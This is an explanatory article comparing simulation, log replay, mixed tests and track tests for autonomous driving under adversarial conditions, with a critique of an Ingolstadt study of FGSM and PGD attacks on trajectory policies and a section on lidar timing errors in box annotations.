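# Simulation versus real-world data for testing autonomous driving under adversarial conditions

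## Simulated, recorded and physical driving tests

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, software and actuators that drives a car with little or no help from a person. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply measurements, and perception software turns them into a description of the scene. A driving policy, which engineers program by hand or train on examples, turns that description into a planned path or a control command. Some systems instead use a single neural network to compute the steering angle directly from camera images. Developers test automated driving systems in a simulator, against recordings of real drives, or in a physical car on a track or public road.

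Most of this testing happens off the road because road tests are expensive and dangerous. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons: sensors are expensive, collisions damage cars, and nobody can foresee what an immature algorithm will do in a real vehicle. *Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022) emphasizes that a simulator lets engineers vary the parameters that interest them and hold the rest constant. It would also take hundreds of millions of kilometres to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers through road driving alone, and a software update can require new evidence.

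A simulator contains only models of roads, people, sensors and tyres. The reality gap is the difference between simulated observations, behaviour or results and their real counterparts. Recordings avoid part of this gap because their sensor data come from real streets, but they cannot respond to the software under test.

### Six parts of a test

The labels "simulated" and "real" suit the components of an experiment better than the whole. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, applies them to six components. The scenario is the road and the environmental conditions. The actors are the other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and their behaviour. Perception covers sensing and the observations that reach the driving system, and localization is the estimate of the vehicle's own position and state. Actuation covers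 steering, brakes, throttle and the vehicle's response to them. Computing and control is the driving software and its hardware.

Any of the six components can be real while others are simulated. A physical car can drive past virtual pedestrians, and a physical on-board computer can process artificial camera images. The mapping study's scheme also counts the perception component of a recorded dataset as real, even if the test involves no live car. Readers cannot tell from industry labels such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" which components are real, so they have to check each one.

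### One pedestrian in five tests

Take a car that approaches a row of parked vehicles at about 30 km/h. A pedestrian steps out from behind them.

**Open-loop test on a log.** Suppose a car fitted with sensors once met this pedestrian and its human driver braked. The log of that drive contains time-stamped sensor data, the vehicle's own motion and usually annotations, such as a box around each road user. In an open-loop test, the policy receives the log one moment at a time and returns a planned path for each, which a program compares with what the driver did. The policy then receives the next recorded moment regardless of the path it planned, so its output affects only its score. The road, pedestrian, sensor data and position are all real, but the test doesn't involve actuation because nothing moves.

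The two usual scores are the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE). If the policy predicts positions p̂₁ to p̂_T and the reference path has positions p₁ to p_T, then

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t-p_t\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat p_T-p_T\rVert .$$

Suppose a human driver slows for a pedestrian 21 metres ahead and has travelled 8, 14 and 18 metres after one, two and three seconds. A policy that plans to be at 8, 15 and 22 metres at those times would hit the pedestrian. Its errors are 0, 1 and 4 metres, so its average displacement error (ADE) is 5/3, or about 1.67 metres, and its final displacement error (FDE) is 4 metres. A second policy brakes harder than the human, plans 8, 13 and 14 metres, and stops well short of the pedestrian. Its errors are also 0, 1 and 4 metres, so it gets the same ADE and FDE.

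Although that example is contrived, the weakness is general. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. Open-loop tests cover only the situations the expert driver encountered, often penalise sound alternatives to the expert's choice, and usually omit other road users' reactions. Closed-loop results depend on details of the controller and simulator that no log contains. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), earlier work found no reliable correlation between ADE or FDE and closed-loop driving scores. The paper reports a much stronger rank correlation, 0.90, for a newer open-loop score that also counts collisions and progress, but the comparison covered only eight methods, and some still ranked differently on the two scores.

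An open-loop test has no feedback from a policy's output to its later inputs, but it can still use a real car. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran policies live aboard a moving Audi Q8 using only real sensors. They did not pass the policies' output to the controls, so the policies could not affect what happened next.

**Log replay.** The policy steers a simulated car, and what it observes next depends on where the car has gone, so the test is closed-loop for the tested vehicle. Other road users follow their recorded paths regardless of what the car does. *DriveE2E* (2025) works this way, with a simulator generating the views from the tested car. A pedestrian steps out at the recorded second even if the car has already stopped to let her pass, and the driver behind, who in reality would have braked, drives into the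 back of the stationary car.

*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares collisions in replayed traffic with collisions in traffic that reacts. The researchers rebuilt street scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of city recordings, as three-dimensional models. Four planners drove 656 paired episodes, once among replayed vehicles and once among vehicles that brake for an obstacle. Collisions that were not the tested car's fault, almost all of them rear-end collisions under replay, fell from 195 episodes with replayed vehicles to 9 with reactive ones. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139. The abstract presents that rise as a finding, but the confidence interval for the increase includes zero.

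The rebuilt views are a further compromise, because perception is less accurate on them than on real images and gets worse as the car leaves the path that the camera took. The object detector in UniAD, one of the planners, reached an average precision of 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on images that Li and colleagues rendered along the recorded path, and 0.242 on images rendered three metres to the side.

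Log replay can reverse an open-loop result, even though the replayed traffic doesn't react to the planner. In *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), further training raised the open-loop score of a planner named Qwen-Drive by 0.02 to 0.08 points. On the same scenes, the same training lowered its score by 0.32 to 0.44 points when its decisions controlled the car among replayed traffic.

**Closed-loop simulator.** In a full simulation, the other road users also respond. All six components except the driving software can be models, and the policy can influence its own motion, its next observation and what the pedestrian does. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, illustrates why researchers use full simulation. It pairs real recordings with scenes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and only the CARLA scenes can run closed-loop. In those scenes a planner can increase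 its safety by driving slowly, which it can't do in the recordings because the log fixes how far the car gets.

Somebody has to decide how the simulated pedestrian behaves. In the AETHER testbed the probability that a pedestrian near the kerb steps out within a short interval Δt is

$$P = 1-e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t},$$

where the rate λ depends on the gap to the approaching vehicle, on whether that vehicle yields, on the waiting time, on the presence of a marked crossing, on the distance to the kerb and on walking speed. Li and colleagues fitted most of these effects to recorded road entries. They set the effect of yielding as a prior assumption, because the recordings contain few examples of it. The simulated pedestrians do respond sensibly, and in 92% of cases they enter the road earlier when the car yields. But the response to a yielding car is much of what one wants a reactive pedestrian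 for, and it has the least data behind it. Nobody has yet tested whether the testbed's reactive traffic matches real driving.

In one kind of **mixed test**, a real car drives on a real, empty road and software adds the pedestrian. *Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) inserts virtual road users with risky behaviour into the live camera images before the driving software receives them. The car physically brakes, but if it brakes too late, the collision is only virtual. Scenario, localization, actuation and computing are physical, the pedestrian is a model, and perception is a blend of the two. Other mixed tests replace the entire camera stream with a simulated one and keep only the vehicle's motion real. A mixed test can also include a live human. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) couples a real automated shuttle bus with a real cyclist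 on a stationary bicycle in a virtual scene, where each can respond to the other.

**Test track.** Euro NCAP, the body that awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe, stages almost exactly this encounter to test emergency braking. Under the *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a child-sized dummy moves out at 5 km/h from behind two parked vehicles as the car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h, by day and by night. The car, sensors, brakes and asphalt are real, and only the pedestrian is simulated. The laboratory times the dummy so that it would meet a chosen point on the car's front if the car did not react. The dummy does not hesitate or jump back, and in this one respect a track test resembles log replay.

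Six speeds, three impact points and two lighting conditions make 36 combinations, of which the laboratory normally drives only ten, chosen at random. The manufacturer predicts the results of the rest, and may use simulation to do so. A separate bulletin, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), adds variations in which the dummy starts closer to the car's path, the dummy walks out between the two parked vehicles, or the larger vehicle is parked in front of the smaller one.

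| Test | Cost | Safety | Repeatability | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop on a log | Low once the log exists | No risk | Very high | Only what the recording car met | Real sensor data, no consequences |
| Log replay | Low per run; scenes need rebuilding | No risk | High | Recorded situations, new responses by the tested car | Real paths, no reactions |
| Closed-loop simulator | Low per run | No risk | High, not perfect | Widest, including invented dangers | Depends on every model |
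| Mixed test | High | Small risk | Moderate | Dangerous encounters on available roads | Real vehicle, virtual hazard |
| Test track | High | Some risk to staff and equipment | Moderate | A few dozen staged situations | Real vehicle and sensors, dummy pedestrian |

Neither simulation nor track testing is perfectly repeatable. When Li and colleagues repeated identical simulated episodes, 5 to 6% of them changed from collision to no collision or the reverse. On the track, Euro NCAP allows a tolerance of 2 km/h on impact speed because results vary between laboratories, in-house tests and simulations. Its protocol also exempts some cases from routine physical testing, including every head-on encounter with another car, because they exceed what the moving targets can do or risk damage and injury. Manufacturers may submit simulations as evidence for these cases.

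### False confidence and false alarms

A simulator that is easier than real driving produces false confidence, where the policy passes in simulation but the real car fails. One that is too difficult or inaccurate produces false alarms, and engineers then look for a defect that exists only in the simulator. Both terms come from the mapping study.

The same simulator can overestimate one driving system's failures and underestimate another's. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around an indoor track with obstacles and ran the same course in a digital copy. A neural network that steers directly from camera images left the simulated track in all five runs but completed all five real ones. A modular system that detects obstacles by lidar had no failures in eight simulated runs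 and four in eight real ones. The study had few runs, and results from an indoor model car may not apply to full-size vehicles. Still, no single upward or downward adjustment to the simulated failure rates could have corrected both results.

Confirming that a simulated crash is a false alarm requires a physical test of the same scenario. The 195 rear-end and similar collisions in the AETHER experiment are therefore only probable false alarms. Li and colleagues compared one simulation with another, which shows that the test result depends on the traffic model but not which model is closer to real traffic.

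### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers use the phrase "adversarial conditions" for three rather different things, and a policy that copes with one of them may fail at another.

In a perturbed-input test, an attacker alters the data that the policy receives in a way chosen to cause harm. For example, a pedestrian is two metres to the right, but the policy receives a slightly different distance. Most of this work is done only in simulation. *AD²* (2026) evaluates published attacks on camera-based driving systems in closed-loop simulation and leaves real vehicles to a follow-up study, citing their expense and the difficulty of covering varied scenarios with them.

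Searched-for scenarios leave the car's inputs unaltered and make the traffic hostile. A program looks for the moment, speed and angle at which a pedestrian or another car causes the most trouble, but it can succeed by producing collisions that are unavoidable or unrealistic. At 30 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs more than four metres to stop, so no policy that relies on braking can avoid a pedestrian who appears two metres ahead. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), which generates hostile encounters between vehicles in closed-loop simulation, therefore also reports how often a vehicle leaves the drivable area, as a sign of an invalid attack, and how closely the simulated motion matches real traffic.

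Night, rain and glare are naturally bad conditions that nobody optimises against a particular driving policy. Euro NCAP includes a night test in which a stopped oncoming car shines its headlights from behind the pedestrian's path. The protocol requires a dry track and no precipitation, so it excludes rain. Euro NCAP asks manufacturers for data from real driving in conditions that interfere with perception.

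### The attacks FGSM and PGD

Two methods of perturbing inputs recur throughout the literature. Both need access to the inside of the policy. Write s for the list of numbers that the policy receives and L for the loss, a measure of how far the policy's output lies from the reference path. The gradient ∇L gives, for each input number, the rate at which the loss grows when that number increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

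$$\tilde s = s+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s)\big).$$

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any single number. A small change δ raises the loss by roughly ∇L·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, that sum is largest when every entry moves the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, so only the sign of the gradient matters. For example, if the pedestrian's sideways distance is 2.00 metres, ε is 0.05 and the gradient for that entry is positive, the policy receives 2.05. Every other entry also shifts by 0.05, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient.

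The approximation holds only near the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$s^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{[s-\varepsilon,\;s+\varepsilon]}\Big(s^{(k)}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s^{(k)})\big)\Big),\qquad s^{(0)}=s.$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π cuts any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. Despite the "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. Mohan and colleagues used ten steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.05, so the projection reduced the largest possible change to a number from 0.10 to 0.05. Because PGD can follow a curved loss surface, it usually does more damage than FGSM within the same budget. It searches only locally, so a policy that withstands it may still do worse on another input within the budget.

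### Faults in the recording

An attack on recorded data starts from numbers that may already be wrong. A data artefact is a pattern that recording, annotation or processing has put into a dataset and that was never present in the traffic. Mohan and colleagues name three groups, and the pedestrian can illustrate each:

- Annotation: the box around her sits half a metre away from the lidar points it should enclose, or changes size from one frame to the next.
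- Timing: the dataset pairs a camera image with a lidar scan from a tenth of a second earlier, and in that time a car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres.
- State construction: the policy receives only the ten nearest road users, so she vanishes if she is the eleventh, and zeros fill the empty places if there are fewer than ten.

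## Attacks on driving policies at recorded intersections in Ingolstadt

Mohan and colleagues argue that purely virtual tests miss faults in the annotation, timing and state construction of real driving data, which affect how robust a policy is. They trained three policies on recordings from three intersections in the Bavarian city of Ingolstadt, ran them in a moving car and attacked their inputs. The policies' errors grew from a few centimetres to between five and eight metres. This is strong evidence that the policies are fragile, but much weaker evidence about simulation, because the experiment had no simulated part.

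### The car and the recordings

The Audi Q8 has six cameras, a lidar and a positioning unit that combines satellite navigation with motion sensors. It runs Autoware, which is open-source driving software. *DrivIng* (Rößle, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used the same vehicle platform to record an 18 km route. The lidar in that recording has 128 beams and rotates 20 times a second, and the positioning unit is accurate to about a centimetre.

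The training data come from *UrbanIng-V2X* (Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset made at the same university. It contains 34 sequences of 20 seconds, chosen from about eight hours of recordings. Seventeen are from the first intersection, ten from the second and seven from the third. Two instrumented cars drove through each scene while sensors on roadside poles recorded the same traffic. Annotators drew a three-dimensional box around each road user for every tenth of a second of recording, and the boxes then went through three cycles of review and correction.

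The annotations still contain some error. The annotators worked on a point cloud merged from all the lidars, which scan the same object at slightly different moments. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues estimate that this misplaces an object moving at 50 km/h by up to 0.7 m, roughly the distance it covers during one lidar rotation, and they call the error unavoidable. Objects that only the cameras can see may have no box. The 0.7 m figure is a worst-case estimate, whereas researchers have measured annotation error directly for Argoverse 2 and TruckScenes.

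Mohan and colleagues chose one car in each sequence whose driver the policies should imitate. They kept a moment only if the log contained the car's whole future path and the annotations were consistent. The log has ten moments a second and each future path covers 20 steps, or two seconds, so the 34 sequences can supply at most about 6,100 samples. They do not report how many of these the filter removed.

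### From a street scene to 97 numbers

The policies receive no images. State construction reduces each moment to 97 numbers:

- Four describe the car's own motion: speed, acceleration, rate of turn and absolute heading.
- Three describe the lane: the car's sideways distance from the centre line, its heading relative to the lane, and the lane's curvature.
- Eighty describe the ten nearest road users within 60 m, in order of distance. Each has eight features: relative position forwards and sideways, relative heading, relative speed, length, width, a class number and distance.
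- Ten are validity flags, with a 1 for each slot that holds a real road user and a 0 for each empty one.

If taken as measurements, the zeros in an empty slot would describe an object with no length or width, at the car's position and moving at the car's speed. The flag lets the network distinguish this placeholder from a measurement.

Other researchers handle empty slots differently. Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, filled them with a placeholder vehicle at the edge of sensor range, travelling at the same speed as the car, because such a vehicle should not affect the decision. The traffic-scene generation model in *Apollo World* (2026) masks its empty slots.

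The opposite problem, having more road users than the state's ten slots can hold, may be more common at these intersections. The annotated frames contain on average 104, 129 and 78 objects at the three locations. Those totals include objects beyond 60 m and objects that a single car cannot detect, so fewer were available to fill the test car's slots. Still, ten slots fill up quickly at a busy junction, and a road user left out of the state may be about to cross the car's path.

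*Fixed-Dimensional and Permutation Invariant State Representation of Autonomous Driving* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) points out that sorting objects by distance also makes the state jump when two of them change places in the order. Suppose a pedestrian is 9.99 m away and a van 10.01 m. If measurement noise adds 3 cm to the pedestrian's distance, the two swap slots, and up to sixteen numbers change at once, some of them by several units. The policy's output may then change abruptly even though the traffic has hardly changed. An attack that can alter each number by only 0.05 cannot reproduce this swap, so a policy could withstand the attack and still be vulnerable to a few centimetres of ordinary noise added before the objects are sorted.

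### Three policies and a live test

All three policies turn the 97 numbers into a path of 20 steps. The first is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network with two hidden layers of 512 units. It is trained by behaviour cloning, so it learns to reproduce the human driver's path. The second, also trained by behaviour cloning, is a Transformer that handles the car, the lane and each road user as separate tokens and learns which of them to weigh against each other. The third has the same architecture as the MLP but is trained in the style of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A separate network learns to distinguish the driver's paths from the policy's, and the policy also learns to produce paths that this network classifies as the driver's.

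In the open-loop test aboard the car, a person drove while Autoware built the state from live sensor data. Three policies, three conditions (no attack, FGSM and PGD) and three intersections make 27 combinations.

The attacker in this experiment has already bypassed the perception software, can write directly into the state and knows the network's internals. The evaluation also builds its target from the path the driver later took. That path does not exist yet during a live drive, and the paper does not explain how the attack obtained it in real time. The results are best read as a measure of how badly a small change could affect the policy, not as a demonstration of what an attacker could do to a passing car.

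### Errors under attack

Without an attack, every average ADE and FDE was below 0.09 m. FGSM added 1.84 to 1.87 m to the FDE in eight of the nine combinations of policy and intersection, and 2.90 m in the ninth. PGD added 5.2 to 7.9 m. At 30 km/h a car covers less than 17 m in two seconds, so the errors under PGD are a third to a half of the distance travelled. In the worst cases the planned path left the lane or overshot the exit of a turn. Many of these paths were still smooth, so a monitor that checks only for physically impossible motion could miss them.

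The table shows how many metres PGD added to the final error at each intersection, with the lowest value in each column in bold. The means are recalculated from Mohan and colleagues' figures.

| Policy | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 | Mean, PGD | Mean, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | **5.24** | 7.93 | 5.80 | 6.32 | 1.85 |
| Transformer | 6.73 | **5.30** | 6.75 | **6.26** | **1.85** |
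| GAIL-style | 5.79 | 7.91 | **5.21** | 6.30 | 2.20 |

On average, the three policies were almost equally robust, although the abstract reports "markedly different robustness profiles". Their mean ADEs under PGD were within 6 cm of each other, about 1%, and each policy was the most robust at one crossing. PGD increased the mean ADEs by 3.53, 3.51 and 3.52 m. The paper also describes the MLP as the policy that degraded most under PGD, which is true at crossing 2, by a margin of 3 cm, but at crossing 1 it degraded least. The Transformer did best at crossing 2, where the other two did worst, so the results do not support the paper's statement that geometrically difficult crossings consistently produce larger errors for every model.

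The gaps between policies are larger at individual crossings, up to 2.6 m, and some may be real. But each combination has only one published average, with no number of runs or measure of spread. The policies also may not have received the same inputs. The results give the MLP's final error without an attack at crossing 3 as 0.059, 0.060 and 0.085 m, one value for each condition. A fixed network gives the same output for the same input, so the three conditions probably came from different stretches of driving. If so, differences in traffic could explain the gaps between policies just as well.

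The nine PGD values also fall into four tight clusters, near 5.2, 5.8, 6.7 and 7.9 m, which do not correspond to either the policy or the crossing. A few traffic situations may dominate the averages, but the published figures are not detailed enough to check this.

### One budget for unlike quantities

The attack allowed each of the 97 numbers to move by up to 0.05, whatever its unit. Mohan and colleagues state openly that they did not normalize the features. If headings are in radians and curvature is in units per metre, the budget has very different meanings across the state:

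| Entry | Effect of a change of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Position | 5 cm, a fourteenth of the worst-case annotation error in the recordings |
| Speed | 0.18 km/h |
| Heading | 2.9 degrees |
| Lane curvature | A straight lane becomes a bend with a radius of 20 m |
| Class number | Class 2 becomes 2.05, which is not a class |
| Validity flag | 1 becomes 0.95, or 0 becomes 0.05 |

A shift of 0.05 is very mild for positions and moderate for headings, where rotating a 17 m path by 2.9 degrees moves its end by about 0.8 m. It is severe for curvature. A policy that followed the shifted curvature exactly at 30 km/h would plan to finish nearly 7 m from where a straight lane leads, which is about the size of the PGD errors. The policies probably do not follow it so literally, because FGSM also shifts the curvature entry by the full 0.05 and adds only about 1.9 m of error in most cases. Attacks on one group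 of features at a time could show whether the curvature entry causes most of the damage, and Mohan and colleagues list them as future work.

The class numbers and flags have a different problem, since no traffic scene could produce the altered values. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same fault in attacks on tables of mixed data. In one example, a feature records whether a web page uses a certain function, and an attack sets it to 0.5, which corresponds to no web page. The paper's method scales the budget to each feature's range and restricts categories to permitted values. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained attack changed a category entry that should be 0 or 1 to 247,739. A budget of 0.05 prevents changes that large, but it still allows invalid values.

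Entries can also contradict each other. For example, a pedestrian 3 m ahead and 4 m to the right is 5 m away. The attack may change these numbers to 3.05 m, 4.05 m and 4.95 m, but a pedestrian at the new position would be 5.07 m away. An error in locating the pedestrian could not produce that combination, because the software calculates the distance from the position.

*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) measures how much physically impossible inputs inflate an attack's effect in a related task, predicting where another vehicle will go. Its attacks on the predictor Trajectron++ used recordings of left turns that people had made in a driving simulator. When the attack could shift the other vehicle's recorded positions freely within 0.9 m, the average error rose from 0.115 to 4.05 m, but the altered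 paths required average accelerations of more than 50 m/s², over five times the acceleration of gravity. When the attack instead altered acceleration and steering within drivable limits, the error reached only 1.03 m, or 0.25 m if the vehicle also had to complete roughly the same manoeuvre afterwards.

*DTP-Attack* (2026) also notes that earlier PGD attacks on coordinates produced unrealistic trajectories. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) uses the attacks of Schumann and colleagues, which produce drivable trajectories.

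Their correction factor does not apply to Ingolstadt, because the state there describes a single instant and contains no past path to keep drivable. Successive states can still be inconsistent in a similar way, because the attack treats each moment separately. It can move a cyclist 5 cm forwards and then 5 cm back a tenth of a second later. That implies an extra speed of 1 m/s, but the attack may change the speed entry by at most 0.05.

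### Why many small changes add up

A linear policy shows how changes of 0.05 can move a path by metres. Let one output y, say the sideways position at the end of the path, be a weighted sum of the 97 inputs, and let every weight have a size of 0.3, so that a change of 1 in any input moves the output by 0.3 m. The worst attack moves each input by the full budget in the direction that increases y:

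$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\sum_{i=1}^{97} w_i\delta_i=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{97}|w_i|=0.05\times0.3\times97\approx1.46\ \text{m}.$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form of this calculation. The change in the output equals the budget times the average magnitude of the weights times the number of inputs, so small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output.

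If each input instead moves by 0.05 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel. The typical size of the sum is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{97} w_i^2}=0.05\times0.3\times\sqrt{97}\approx0.15\ \text{m},$$

about a tenth of the worst case. A policy can therefore tolerate random sensor noise and still fail under an attack with the same budget. Mohan and colleagues report no run with random changes, one of several control experiments that would help to separate a weakness of the policy from an artefact of the data.

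If only five road users are nearby, the other five slots contain 40 padded features, which the attack can also alter. These features contribute 40 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.6 m, or 41% of the worst case, although they describe no road users. If the evaluator reset the padding to zero after the attack, the worst case would fall to 0.86 m, so the robustness score would change even though the policy and traffic stayed the same.

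Training does not necessarily protect a network from this. In the first layer of an MLP, the error signal adjusts each weight in proportion to its input. A padded feature has an input of zero, so moments with an empty slot do not adjust those weights. The network learns them only from moments when the slot holds a real road user. If an attacker then writes 0.05 into an empty slot, the network may respond much as it would to real data, unless it has learned to use the flag to ignore empty slots. Nobody has reported how often slots were empty in Ingolstadt or how much the padding contributed to the measured errors.

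The value of 0.3 is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, so the closeness of 1.46 m to the FGSM results has little significance. The example also leaves out curvature. Because its one output is linear, FGSM already finds the worst case, and PGD reaches the same perturbation after five steps of 0.01. In Ingolstadt, however, PGD added on average 3.2 times as much final error as FGSM.

Some of that gap may come from the networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that image classifiers behave in a markedly non-linear way even within small perturbations, and more so in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The loss may also contribute. It sums squared errors over 20 positions, and without an attack those errors are only centimetres. The first gradient therefore depends on small existing errors and may not point in the direction in which the path is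 easiest to move. PGD can correct the direction at the next step, which would help even against a perfectly linear policy. The error figures do not establish Mohan and colleagues' suggestion that FGSM exploits a local linearity shared by the architectures, though it may be right.

### Night driving and the separation of training from testing

The paper lists an evaluation "across day and night conditions" among its contributions, but it divides its results only by policy, attack and crossing. The recordings would allow a comparison of day and night, since eight of the 34 sequences were recorded at night. The policies receive no images, so darkness cannot affect them directly, but it can affect the perception software that supplies the state. On the *DrivIng* route, Rößle and colleagues trained and tested detectors separately for day and night. A camera-based detector's average precision was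 35.9% by day and 22.4% at night, and a lidar-based detector's was 79.3% by day and 66.1% at night. They attribute the lidar detector's decline to fewer nearby objects at night. Whether a state is easier to attack when it is built from night-time data remains untested.

Mohan and colleagues also describe no division of the recordings, so it is unclear whether the training and test data were separate. If all the evaluation data came from new live drives, the traffic was new to the policies even though the intersections were not. But they also call their framework offline and refer to targets built from annotations and logged data, so the training and test data may have overlapped.

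Overlap would matter because frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues warn that randomly splitting individual frames between training and testing can produce misleadingly high scores. Even when they kept whole sequences together, a detector's average precision was 38.2% at intersections it had been trained on and 24.2% at others. That experiment tested object detection, but it used the same 34 sequences. The MLP has about 354,000 parameters and at most 6,100 highly similar training samples, so it could probably memorize much of its training data.

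Without an attack, the errors are very small for a two-second forecast of a human driver. A constant error of 0.1 m/s² in the predicted acceleration would put the final position off by 20 cm, but the average final error here was between 4 and 9 cm. In the tests by Schumann and colleagues, Trajectron++ had a final error of 28 cm after only 1.2 seconds, though it was predicting another vehicle's path and had less information about it. The low errors in Ingolstadt could be due to memorized recordings or to long waits at red lights, because a stationary car is easy to predict. Testing on an intersection left out of the training data, and reporting errors separately for moving and stationary samples, would help to distinguish these explanations.

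### The untested claim about real data

To show that simulation misses something, one would have to run the same policies and attacks in a simulator and compare the results. The group's earlier simulator work does not provide this comparison. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) used FGSM against an agent in Highway-env, a simplified highway simulator. In AImotion Bavaria's *robust reinforcement learning for autonomous systems*, the group describes sharper losses on simulated highways than in simulated merging. Those agents had a different task, and the researchers scored them by reward and collisions, so their results cannot be converted into metres of path error.

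A closer comparison was possible, because both Ingolstadt datasets come with a digital twin, a copy of the recorded streets in the CARLA simulator. Rößle and colleagues describe two ways to use their twin. In the first, the simulator places every road user at its annotated position at each moment. In the second, the simulator starts from a recorded scene and the policy under test drives the car, while the other vehicles follow their recorded routes and react to the traffic around them.

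The twin would still have faults from the recording. It takes positions from the annotations, so a misplaced box becomes a misplaced vehicle. The simulated lidar then matches the wrong position exactly, so the error in the path remains but no longer shows up as a disagreement between label and sensor.

The experiment did not vary annotation quality either. Mohan and colleagues discarded inconsistent samples before training, which is sensible for producing a good policy but removed much of the data that their argument is about. The argument could be tested by training one policy on the filtered samples and another on the unfiltered ones, or one on clean labels and another on the same labels with known errors added, and then attacking both policies.

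All three policies also received their state as a list of 97 numbers built in the same way. The experiment can therefore compare architectures and training methods, but it does not test the abstract's conclusion that "state-structure design" critically influences stability under attack.

This artefact is also among the weakest arguments against simulation, because a simulated policy with a fixed number of slots needs padding and sorting too. Huegle and colleagues measured such an effect entirely in simulation. They trained lane-change policies on a ring road, some with a fixed grid of 20 slots and some with a network that accepts any number of vehicles. When the training data contained only moments with at most six surrounding vehicles, the fixed-slot policy's score in a 30-vehicle test fell from 202 to 187, while the other policy's fell only from 216 to 214. These scores measure driving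 performance without an attack, but researchers could repeat the comparison with one. Misplaced boxes and mistimed measurements are a better reason to use real data, because a simulator has the exact position of every object at every moment and contains such errors only if somebody adds them.

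## Object boxes annotated at the wrong moment in Argoverse 2 and TruckScenes

*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates the annotation errors in two public datasets: Argoverse 2, recorded by a passenger car, and MAN TruckScenes, recorded by trucks. Justo Miro and colleagues found boxes up to 2.5 m from where the object had been, compared with a worst case of 0.7 m at city speed in Ingolstadt. They attribute the errors mainly to the time a lidar needs to scan its surroundings.

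### How a rotating lidar misplaces a box

A typical lidar turns ten times a second, so one sweep takes 100 ms and the laser points in different directions at different moments. The dataset nevertheless gives all the boxes from that sweep a single time stamp. Suppose this stated moment is the start of the sweep, and another car is driving past:

1. At the stated moment, the other car is at a certain point on the road.
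2. The laser reaches the car 30 ms later. The car has moved on, and the lidar records it at its new position.
3. Software corrects all the points for the recording vehicle's own motion, but not for the other car's.
4. An annotator fits a box to the points.
5. The dataset stores the box under the stated moment, so the other car appears 30 ms further along its path than it was.

The displacement is the object's speed multiplied by the time offset:

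$$d = v\,\Delta t,\qquad \Delta t = t_{\text{capture}}-t_{\text{stated}} .$$

A car driving through a city at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) moves 0.42 m in 30 ms. A car on a motorway at 30 m/s moves 0.9 m in the same time and 3 m during a full sweep. Some datasets set the timestamp at the middle of the sweep, so the offset can be negative, which leaves the box behind the object.

The third step, correcting for the recording vehicle's own motion, is easier because the vehicle measures that motion. Without this correction, the error can reach 2 m at 72 km/h, according to *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset recorded by two cooperating cars. The correction requires a capture time for each laser point, which some datasets lack. Correcting for another car's motion also requires that car's speed, which isn't known in advance.

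In *HiMo*, Zhang, Khoche and colleagues (2025) studied how this distorts the points themselves. With a single lidar, the distortion is most visible when an object lies where the sweep begins and ends, because the lidar captures some parts of it almost a full turn after others. With two lidars that point in opposite directions, every fast object appears twice. The two copies are captured 50 ms apart, which separates them by 1.5 m at 30 m/s, and the annotator has to decide where to put the box.

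Correcting only for the recording vehicle's motion left lidar points on moving vehicles misplaced by an average of 0.62 m in fast scenes from Argoverse 2 and 0.94 m in motorway recordings from Scania trucks and buses. Zhang and colleagues reduced these errors to 0.07 m and 0.27 m by estimating each point's velocity from consecutive sweeps and moving the point accordingly. They present this as the first method of its kind, although *Lidar with Velocity* (2021) had already corrected the distortion of moving objects by combining a lidar with a camera.

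### Estimating where the objects were

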